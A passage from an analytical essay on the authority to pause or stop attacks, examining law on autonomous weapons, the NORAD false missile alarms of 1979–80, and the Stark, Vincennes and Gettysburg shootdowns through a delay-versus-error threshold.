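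An attacker who learns that a target is civilian already has to stop if possible, and the opponents are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The weakness in their case is that this duty depends on whether the attack can be stopped. Article 57(2)(b) does not expressly require a state to build weapons that it can recall, and on the British reading nobody has a duty to suspend an attack that nobody can practically stop. A state could thus narrow its own duty by buying weapons that it cannot recall. A rule on deactivation would close that gap.

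An absolute rule that every weapon must be recallable after launch would go too far, because many ordinary homing missiles cannot be recalled and few governments consider them unlawful for that reason. A workable rule would have to account for flight time, since losing control of a missile for twenty seconds is very different from losing control of a loitering munition for six hours. The December draft took a step toward this by calling for "timely" deactivation, but it did not specify what counts as timely.

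### Who may stop a system

None of these rules specifies which person or post can stop a sensor-to-decision system. The Protocol places duties on people who plan, order or carry out attacks, but leaves each armed force to decide which of them can stop one. The UN text relies on a responsible chain of command. The "governable" principle makes the Pentagon as a whole responsible for ensuring that someone can switch off its AI.

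Directive 3000.09 comes closest to covering a compromised targeting system, because it requires that trained operators have procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. The Department of Defense defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. That definition works well enough for one ship or one battery. On a network serving ten batteries, however, each crew may be able to deactivate its own launcher but not to exclude the feed that is misleading all ten. A network security official who discovers the intrusion may be able to cut the feed but lack the authority to order the crews to hold fire.

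The directive lists by title the officials who must agree before certain autonomous weapons enter development or service, but it has no equivalent list of people who can require that one be withdrawn.

There are good reasons not to fix a list of who can stop an attack in a treaty or a department-wide policy. Armies organise their headquarters differently, and a rule that gave the power to only one rank could prevent the nearest person from acting. The details belong in rules of engagement, standing orders and targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in 2026. But governments keep many of these documents secret, so outsiders often learn who could have stopped an attack only from the investigation afterwards.

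Existing rules cover who may restart an attack even less than who may stop one. Article 57 allows an attacker to suspend an attack, which implies that the attack may resume, but it doesn't settle who must first declare the data sound. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon may continue after obtaining further input from its operator, but an operator who sees the same corrupted data may just approve the same mistake again.

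## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

The American network for detecting a nuclear attack divided authority over its data more clearly than most battlefield systems do. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged whether missiles were coming, and only the president could order a nuclear response. Duty officers below him could declare a warning false. They had to do so on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, when faults in NORAD's computers caused screens to display Soviet attacks that were not happening.

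### How a warning gained credence

Satellites detected a launch first, from the heat of the missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two senators who investigated the June alarms, treats this pairing as a critical part of the design because natural heat sources can resemble a launch in satellite data but do not look like missiles on radar.

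NORAD received all the data and sent its analysis to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to those posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays that would show a submarine missile attack, and only one depended on NORAD's computers.

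When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts joined a telephone conference. The lowest level was the missile display conference. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine ones in 1979, plus 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were another 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Over the eighteen months, possible threats came up about twice a week. NORAD's commander ended such a conference by judging whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

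According to a 1977 White House table, a threat assessment conference would immediately become a missile attack conference, the last step, if NORAD rated the threat as medium or high. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published the table.

None of the duty officers could launch a missile, which made it safer to let them judge the data. If they accepted a false warning, more senior people joined the call and could still reject it, but rejecting a real one might use up the minutes in which anyone could respond. SAC's duty controller could also send bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines, and his instructions at the time were to do so on any indication of an attack.

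### 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m., displays at NORAD and the other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The data came from a realistic test scenario. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that it had all the features of an attempt to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

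Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was not real and properly began alert procedures, while the Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected no missiles from submarines.

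The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way at eight minutes after the test data appeared. This assessment may have come later in the same process.

By then ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post had taken off. The command post was the aircraft from which a president would control US forces in a nuclear war, but neither the president nor the defence secretary was on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered them to do so. But Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that the control centres for Minuteman land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, and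 Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown may not have counted a preliminary warning as a change of alert level, but Kimball's version is much harder to reconcile with Brown's.

NORAD was testing software on its operational computer system when a simulated attack somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The popular story that somebody loaded the wrong training tape is therefore also doubtful.

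### 3 and 6 June 1980

A different fault first appeared on 28 May 1980. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at almost the same time the display at the Maryland centre showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began investigating.

The 3 June fault began at roughly 2:26 a.m. Washington time and lasted about half an hour. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account, Brown's memo to Carter (U.S. Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and NORAD's chronology (National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*).

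| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display showed 2 missiles from submarines and, within seconds, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. |
| Under 2 | SAC sent crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The display soon cleared, and SAC had them shut the engines down but stay aboard. |
| 6 | SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. |
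| 12 | The Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles from submarines. |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference. His display then showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. |
| 24 | He raised the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended. |
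| 33 | SAC ended its alert. |

At 24 minutes, the duty officer called a threat assessment conference, even though every command post was by then convinced that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference set off survival measures whatever the reason for calling it, so the Pacific airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position near Washington but did not take off. NORAD's commander could have closed the lower conference instead of letting the incident move to a threat assessment conference.

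Three days later, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration, hoping the fault would recur so that engineers could find it. It recurred at 3:38 p.m. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the Maryland centre's 2,020. NORAD had added software to catch a repeat, but it did not identify the error immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD's search for the fault on the live system had caused a false alarm, as test data had seven months earlier.

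The check went faster this time. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference after two minutes, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. The conference ended two minutes later, although false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes and SAC held its alert until the seventeenth minute. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, also lists a threat assessment conference that day, but this is probably a mistake. Odom wrote in a memo in the National Security Archive collection that officers kept the incident below that level, and Hart and Goldwater do not list such a conference either.

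Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a device that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. To show that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. This fault does not explain a display of 6 or 9,000 missiles. Brown also reported to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in later tests.

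### Why officers could reject the data

NORAD's own display never showed the false missiles in June, because its data bypassed the faulty device. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other posts. When SAC telephoned about the first missiles, the two headquarters were looking at different information. The direct satellite and radar feeds gave SAC good reason to believe NORAD's display over its own.

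Air Force personnel told Senate investigators that the numbers displayed in 1980 had followed no logical pattern and had differed between command posts. Not every fault would produce those clues. In November 1979, a coherent false attack appeared at every post, so comparing screens would have seemed to confirm it, much as radars that share a bad clock confirm each other's errors. In both cases, sensor data from before the corrupted computer exposed the mistake.

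That access did not cover the radars that tracked land-based missiles, which reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display showed those radars detecting 2,020 missiles, its officers could look at the satellite data but had to rely on NORAD for the radar data.

The check was also easier because the sensors had detected nothing. On the night of 14 March 1980, they had picked up real Soviet missiles, launched near the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, records that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. SAC had already changed its readiness, and the president's command aircraft had begun to roll. If the chip had failed that night, a glance at the raw data would not have shown whether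 the warning was false. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the alarms, worried that a false alarm might coincide with a Soviet test, or come during a political crisis, when officials might have been much more nervous.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had a harder problem on 26 September 1983 because the raw sensor data were wrong. His country's new warning satellites reported several American launches after sunlight reflected off high clouds. Petrov later said that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors because nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He was right, but his reasoning depended on a guess about American plans and on the small number of missiles reported. Forden thinks that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles.

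### What a few minutes were worth

Soviet land-based missiles needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner and destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts an alarm in October 1979, when a radar wrongly indicated a missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom, who was military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote that the alarm made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

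Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He describes Brzezinski waiting at 3 a.m. to tell Carter about 2,200 incoming missiles, until Odom called to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, but in June officers rejected the data well before the conference that would normally have alerted the White House. His account is therefore weak evidence of how close anyone came to waking the president.

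The main reason for haste is that an attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1968 SAC history that described a policy of firing on warning as the best military answer to submarine strikes on the silos. It also cites a 1975 RAND study that estimated Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. With 30 minutes' warning, a six-minute check and a seven-minute launch would leave 17 minutes to reach the president and decide. With four or five minutes' warning, the launch would come too late even without a check. A slow check would therefore do the most harm when the warning time fell between these two.

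The United States did not need to save its silos to be able to retaliate, because Soviet forces could not reliably find American missile submarines at sea. Waiting therefore put only part of the retaliatory force at risk. This reduces the potential harm from delay, while the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake remains enormous, so under the rule for pausing, even a small chance of bad data justifies a check.

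But submarines need an order to fire, and an attack could kill the people who would send it. Airborne command posts partly solved this problem because they could survive the loss of headquarters on the ground. Starting the bombers' engines also made it safer to keep checking the warning, because the crews could escape if it proved real. Hart and Goldwater called starting the engines prudent for that reason. However, Soviet forces might have noticed the alert and begun one of their own. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an unnamed American defence official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

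Bruce Blair, a nuclear strategy scholar, argued that war planning also weakened the safeguards. In the late 1970s, American war plans came to include launching missiles while under attack, and he saw less insistence after that on first confirming that an attack was real.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to unleashing nuclear war in June. The GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Crews had certainly started engines and command aircraft too early, which supports the GAO's wording, but the senators were right that an attack would have required many further decisions.

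### The repairs

NORAD moved software testing to a separate $16 million facility in Colorado Springs that had no electrical connection to the computers in Cheyenne Mountain. It also stopped using blank missile warnings to test its communication lines and sent ordinary test messages instead. These messages have no field for the number of missiles, so a random error in one can't look like an attack.

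For real warnings, NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of the message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the results differ, something changed in transit. The first calculation has to happen before the data reach any part that might corrupt them, or the corrupted version would pass the check. The check would not have stopped the November alarm, because the test data were false before anyone sent them.

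NORAD's staff also got a display of outgoing warnings, and its commander now had to release each one. He could stop false data from spreading, but the release added a human step during a real attack. SAC also changed its rule so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the crews, which left them less time to escape.

Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the job of judging whether an attack was real separate from that of responding to it. They also asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that began with false data in the warning system. The repairs made accidental errors less likely, but an enemy who planted false data could still hope that officers would dismiss the real missiles that followed. Brown had a similar fear and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real warning.

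### Promises of human control

Governments have since promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. The following month, the annual US defence act made it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

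The joint statement and the American law mainly protect the decision and its execution. The law also mentions validating communications from command authorities, but the faults of 1979 and 1980 were in data sent to those authorities. A president who personally ordered retaliation for a nonexistent missile attack would comply with both. The wording of the 2022 review is better here because "informing" a decision includes warning of an attack, but the review does not bind later administrations.

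Even that wording does not specify what the human must be able to see. If software merged the satellite data, the radar data and NORAD's analysis into a single assessment, and SAC lost its separate display of the raw data, the duty officer would still be in the loop but would have nothing to compare the assessment with.

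## Three US warships: Stark in 1987, Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

NORAD's duty officers could compare their data with data from three other command posts, and none of them could fire anything. A warship's captain holds both engagement authority and stop authority. He relies mostly on one team in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks radar contacts and controls weapons. He may have less than four minutes to decide.

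In May 1987 an Iraqi pilot hit the frigate USS Stark before its crew had fired a shot. Less than fourteen months later, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In both cases the ship's radar tracked the aircraft well enough, but the crew failed to act on the data or misread them. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters returning to their carrier.

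### Stark: an hour of warning

Iraq and Iran were at war in 1987, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where American warships patrolled as neutrals. The main source on what happened to Stark is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out. Before Stark entered the Gulf, briefers told its officers that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The rules of engagement said the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack.

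On the evening of 17 May an American radar aircraft tracked an Iraqi Mirage fighter flying south. The destroyer USS Coontz, in port in Bahrain, passed the track on by data link. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* puts the first warning to Stark at 8 p.m., more than an hour before the attack. At about 8:15 Captain Glenn Brindel told the tactical action officer, who ran the combat information centre, to watch the aircraft closely. At 8:55 he asked from the bridge why Stark's own radar was not showing it yet. Shortly afterwards he went to his cabin, and nobody told him when the radar picked it up at about 9:01.

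At 9:02 a radar operator told the tactical action officer that the Mirage would pass within four nautical miles of the Stark. The officer and others on watch had assumed it would come no closer than eleven. A minute later, with the aircraft 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to radio the standard warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait."

The Mirage turned towards Stark at about 9:05 from 32.5 miles away, within the 38-mile nominal range of its Exocet missiles. Nobody in the room noticed the turn for about two minutes, and by the time the tactical action officer saw it on the radar, the pilot was launching his first missile. The officer had someone call the captain's cabin, but nobody answered. He ordered an ensign to the weapons control console and found the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, sitting at it. The executive officer had come in three minutes earlier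 about an administrative matter and had not asked what was going on.

The first radio warning went out at 9:08, when the Mirage was 12 miles away and a missile was already in the air. A sailor took about 45 seconds to run outside and arm the launchers for chaff, the metallic strips that decoy missiles. A lookout shouted that a missile was inbound, but his report did not reach the tactical action officer. The first Exocet hit at 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. Thirty-seven sailors died. The first missile never exploded, yet it did more damage than the second because it carried burning propellant further into the ship.

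Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. Its close-in gun, which can shoot at incoming missiles automatically, stayed on stand-by. The man who operated that gun and one of the fire-control radars had gone to the toilet at about 8:50 and was still away. Another fire-control radar was working but also on stand-by. The captain, Brindel, believed the ship's state of readiness was one level higher than the watch did.

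### What the waiting bought

Nobody on Stark had started an attack, so there was none to pause, but the tactical action officer's "wait" had the same effect as a pause. It shows the harm hesitation can do when nobody uses the time. The crew already knew that the aircraft was an Iraqi Mirage, and had told their headquarters so at about 9:04. They didn't know whether the pilot would attack, and they didn't spend the four minutes of delay trying to find out. The easiest way to do so was the radio call that the officer put off. In terms of the pause rule, q (the chance that waiting reveals an error) was close to zero, so waiting could do almost nothing except add delay.

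The warning need not have led to shooting. If the operator had made the call at 9:03, the crew could have spent the next few minutes manning the empty consoles, arming the chaff and turning the ship so that its weapons had a clear line of fire. Nearly all of this is reversible, like starting bomber engines at Strategic Air Command, so a captain can order it while still unsure whether to fire.

It is less certain how many lives this would have saved. Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system, if used properly, could have defended the ship before it took a first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But the close-in gun had an intermittent fault from a badly connected wire, and the crew had not test-fired it since March. The 37 deaths are therefore better treated as an upper limit on the number that hesitation could have caused that night.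 According to the same report, the Navy accused Brindel of "laxness" and let him and the ship's weapons officer resign without courts-martial.

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. The change directly addressed what had gone wrong, but it also made captains more likely to fire on something that was not a threat.

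### Vincennes: how an airliner became an F-14

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. Both civilian and military aircraft used that airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

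Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system built around a powerful radar that can follow many targets at once. The ship detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. Following procedure, an operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast, so from then on someone had to show that the aircraft was harmless.

The wrong identification came from the IFF equipment. Civilian and military aircraft can both answer in Mode III, while Mode II is military. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with the code 6760 throughout, and Aegis never recorded any other reply from it. But the identification supervisor also had a separate indicator, which received IFF replies from a fixed distance that he had to adjust by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and didn't change the distance for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still set to receive replies from the airfield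 while the airliner flew towards the ship.

At about 10:20 the indicator showed a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought it probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Signals from the airfield would not normally have reached the ship, but that day's weather trapped radio waves near the sea surface and carried them farther. The supervisor used the ship's internal voice circuit to announce a possible F-14.

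The same mismatch between an IFF answer and a track arose in the earlier example of the slow radar clock, but here a person made it. Another operator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III answer, but the aircraft was still labeled an F-14.

Several people checked the airline timetable, but it was little help because the flight was late. At 10:21 an officer jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. Rogers had already told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The ship radioed repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but some were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and the airliner's pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers.

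### The climb that the crew heard as a descent

Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft, and a fighter preparing to attack might have been emitting them. At about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. It was still climbing, as the ship's computers recorded, although several crew members later remembered otherwise.

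| Distance from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's system (feet) | Altitude that an operator later recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | about 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

These recollections are poor evidence of what anyone saw at the time. Fogarty noted that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. The operators seem to have remembered this later reading as an earlier one.

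That can't explain the reports Rogers heard before he fired. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have been calling out only the distance, and listeners took it for altitude. Falling numbers such as "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" would sound like an aircraft coming down. He also called in Navy medical specialists, who proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously alter new information to fit what they are certain is happening. Nobody established which explanation was right.

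The officer who advised Rogers on the air battle passed the reports on without checking them. The correct altitude was on a small screen in front of him, but the large displays the captain used could not show altitude. Rogers turned the firing key at about 10:24, and two missiles left the ship. The first hit Flight 655 eight miles away at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor, and all 290 people on board died.

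### What a pause could have corrected

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the threat. The airliner was covering more than six miles a minute, so another ten seconds would have brought it about one mile closer. In that time, the air-warfare officer could have read the altitude from his screen and told Rogers that the aircraft was climbing.

Rogers had already given his crew more time than that by not firing at 20 miles. This gained about a minute and a half, but nobody used it to compare the reports with the recorded data. A further pause would have helped only if someone had used it to ask a question such as "What altitude does the system show?"

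The American officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the outcome. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive. The aircraft had come from an airfield that fighters used, was flying straight at the ship and wasn't answering. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, it would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data system.

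Events aboard a second ship, the frigate USS Sides, are some evidence for Fogarty's view. Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft, which two of the crew identified as a regular pilgrim flight. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gunfight, but he reached the right answer from much the same information. The published findings record no message passing his judgment to Vincennes, although Rogers had just taken tactical control of Sides.

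A pause might also have left the default label unchanged. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", but it is hard to see what could have shown it was harmless. No American fighter was close enough to identify it by sight, and if the pilot did not hear a warning, he could not answer it. Silence counted as a sign of hostility, even though a busy airline crew would also have been silent.

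### Shared tracks and a headquarters without data

Rogers had asked his headquarters in Bahrain to agree to the engagement, and Rear Admiral Anthony Less could have refused. Less agreed, but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. Less's staff had no usable live data link and could not check the reports from Vincennes. They had airline schedules in another office, but had not plotted them where Less was working. His power to refuse gave the airliner very little protection because he had to rely on information from the ship whose captain wanted to fire.

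The data link between the ships may also have caused some confusion. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. At about 10:22 one of the ship's console operators called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. After the shooting, Vincennes reported that its target had been doing 445 knots, although its own system had recorded about 380. The reported speed was close to the other aircraft's, which suggests that somebody may have mixed up the two. Fogarty found no case of two aircraft sharing one number on the link and so ruled out a crossover of tracks there, but a person could still have used an old number.

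The U.S. Department of Defense report recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large displays and look for a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected track. Both changes would make checks quicker or errors less likely, without making a captain wait longer.

### Putting 37 and 290 into the rule

The two death tolls make a tempting pair of numbers for the pause rule. If D, the loss from delay, is 37, W, the loss from a wrongful attack, is 290, and a pause always exposes the error, then pausing pays when the chance of error exceeds

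37 / (37 + 290) ≈ 0.11.

A captain should check before firing if he sees at least about an 11 per cent chance of error, even when he thinks the target is very probably hostile. If pausing would reveal the error only half the time, that threshold rises to about 20 per cent.

No navy should adopt either figure. D is supposed to be the expected harm from pausing when the threat is real, and most short pauses don't let a missile through. If a ten-second check raised the chance of a Stark-sized disaster by ten percentage points, D would be 3.7 and the threshold would drop to about 1.3 per cent. If the delay were certain to lead to the deaths of 300 sailors, the threshold would be about 51 per cent. The threats also differed. The plane that attacked Stark carried sea-skimming missiles, whereas an F-14 would have had to come within two miles to drop ordinary bombs, although American officers also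 thought that Iran might have fitted F-14s with air-to-surface missiles.

The probability of error is equally hard to estimate. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by radio. Only two were airliners, and 125 were Iranian military aircraft. A crew with that experience would expect a threat. But Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled for 3 July, and the investigation lists eight F-14 patrols from there in the previous eight days. By departures alone, the aircraft was much more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The gunfight made a military flight more likely than usual, though nobody can say by how much.

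Finally, the calculation counts every death equally. Some people would give more weight to the 290 civilians, because the law of war gives civilians a protection that sailors don't have. But a captain has a special duty to his crew, and a government that expects its sailors to go back to the Gulf might give more weight to the 37 sailors.

### Gettysburg: firing on returning jets

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg incident on 4 December 2025, along with three others from the same deployment. The cruiser Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 22 December 2024, the carrier's F/A-18 fighters were returning from a strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. Gettysburg's crew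 mistook one of the fighters for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Within about a minute, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two jets. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the first missile hit its target, whose crew ejected, and the second missed. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Nobody suffered major injuries, but no decision on the cruiser saved the second jet's crew.

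Holding fire would have been risky that night. According to the Navy's summary in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air. Houthi attacks had sometimes left crews only seconds to decide. An order not to fire until every jet had landed would have given an attacker a predictable gap in the group's defenses.

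On the day of the incident, Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear how a cruiser could mistake a friendly jet for a threat, given that the ships of a group share radar and radio links. The information the crew needed was surely available, because Truman was running the flight operations and people on the carrier had every reason to know that its jets were returning. But a shared track helps a crew only if it carries the right identity and the crew believes that identity.

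In a summary reproduced by Seawaves, the Navy blames poor cohesion across the group and too few chances for Gettysburg to train with it. Marine Corps Times describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, and quotes the investigators' finding that the captain had "low situational awareness". A captain who knows equipment has been failing can at least adjust before the next alarm, for example by giving a missing IFF reply even less weight than usual.

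### Who could have restricted Gettysburg's fire

The captain could have ordered his crew to hold fire, and air defence commanders generally have the power to tighten the weapons control status of the ships under them. Neither "weapons tight" nor "weapons hold" would have been a reliable safeguard here, because the crew believed it had identified a missile and was defending the ship.

A narrower restriction might have worked better. The group knew roughly when its aircraft would return and could choose the direction they came from, so its commander could have set aside a corridor where ships had to ask the carrier before firing. A drone that followed the jets home would benefit from the delay, so the corridor would have to be narrow and in force only while aircraft were using it. The carrier would also need a radio operator who could answer at once. Such corridors are an old idea in air defence,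 but they require ships and pilots to practise together, and the investigators found that Gettysburg had done too little of that.

If the pause rule counts only lives, W for the jet is 2, because it carried two people. If a pause had a one-in-ten chance of letting through a hit as deadly as the one on Stark, D would be 3.7 and the threshold about 65 per cent. Gettysburg's crew should then have fired even if the target was more likely to be friendly than hostile. For an airliner with 290 people aboard, the same D gave a threshold of 1.3 per cent. Few pilots would agree to fly under a 65 per cent threshold, and a carrier group would lose much of the protection its aircraft provide if aircrews could not trust their escorts. W must therefore be well above 2, but there is no agreed way to put a number on trust.

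### Telling the captain he is wrong

In its summary, the Navy also criticizes a lack of "forceful backup" on Gettysburg, its term for a subordinate speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake, and repeating the concern until someone deals with it. This matters most on a ship, where the captain can order the crew to fire or to stop, and there may be no time for another officer to step in.

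On Vincennes, Rogers acknowledged the officer who called out "possible commercial air", and the engagement went on. The remark informed the captain but did not require anyone to act on it. In close air support, by contrast, an abort call stops the attack before anyone discusses it. A ship under missile attack couldn't let every sailor halt its fire, because one nervous person could leave it defenceless, but it could let certain operators demand that someone read a disputed fact off the screen before the captain fires. Crowe's review came close to this when he wrote that a senior air-warfare officer should confirm important reports, especially those that change the situation just as the captain nears the point of firing.

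The same incident shows why forcefulness is not enough. The petty officer who gave the false altitude reports was the most insistent person in the room. He thought the officer nominally coordinating the air defence was weak and inexperienced, so he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the captain's team of the aircraft. By the end he was reportedly yelling. He was wrong about the altitude while doing much of what subordinates are expected to do as forceful backup. The air-warfare officer said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt the petty officer.

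That officer was the only person the review chain censured. Crist sent him a letter of censure for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary agreed. Crowe rightly argued that nobody can double-check every report in battle, but the altitude was a single number on a screen in front of the officer at the critical moment.

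On Stark, the operator rightly asked to warn the Mirage, but his superior told him to wait, and the operator doesn't appear to have pressed the point. The executive officer had written authority to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency, and to relieve him if necessary, but he never learned enough to see that there was one. Making it easier to stop the ship's own attack would not have helped that crew. They needed someone to object to the waiting, so a duty to challenge the captain has to cover his failure to act as well as his decision to fire.

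## Missile batteries out of touch with headquarters: Patriot in 2003 and Flight PS752 in 2020

A warship's captain usually works in the same room as his advisers, but the crew of a land-based missile battery may be many miles from the officers who know which aircraft are friendly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In January 2020, an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752), killing all 176 people on board.

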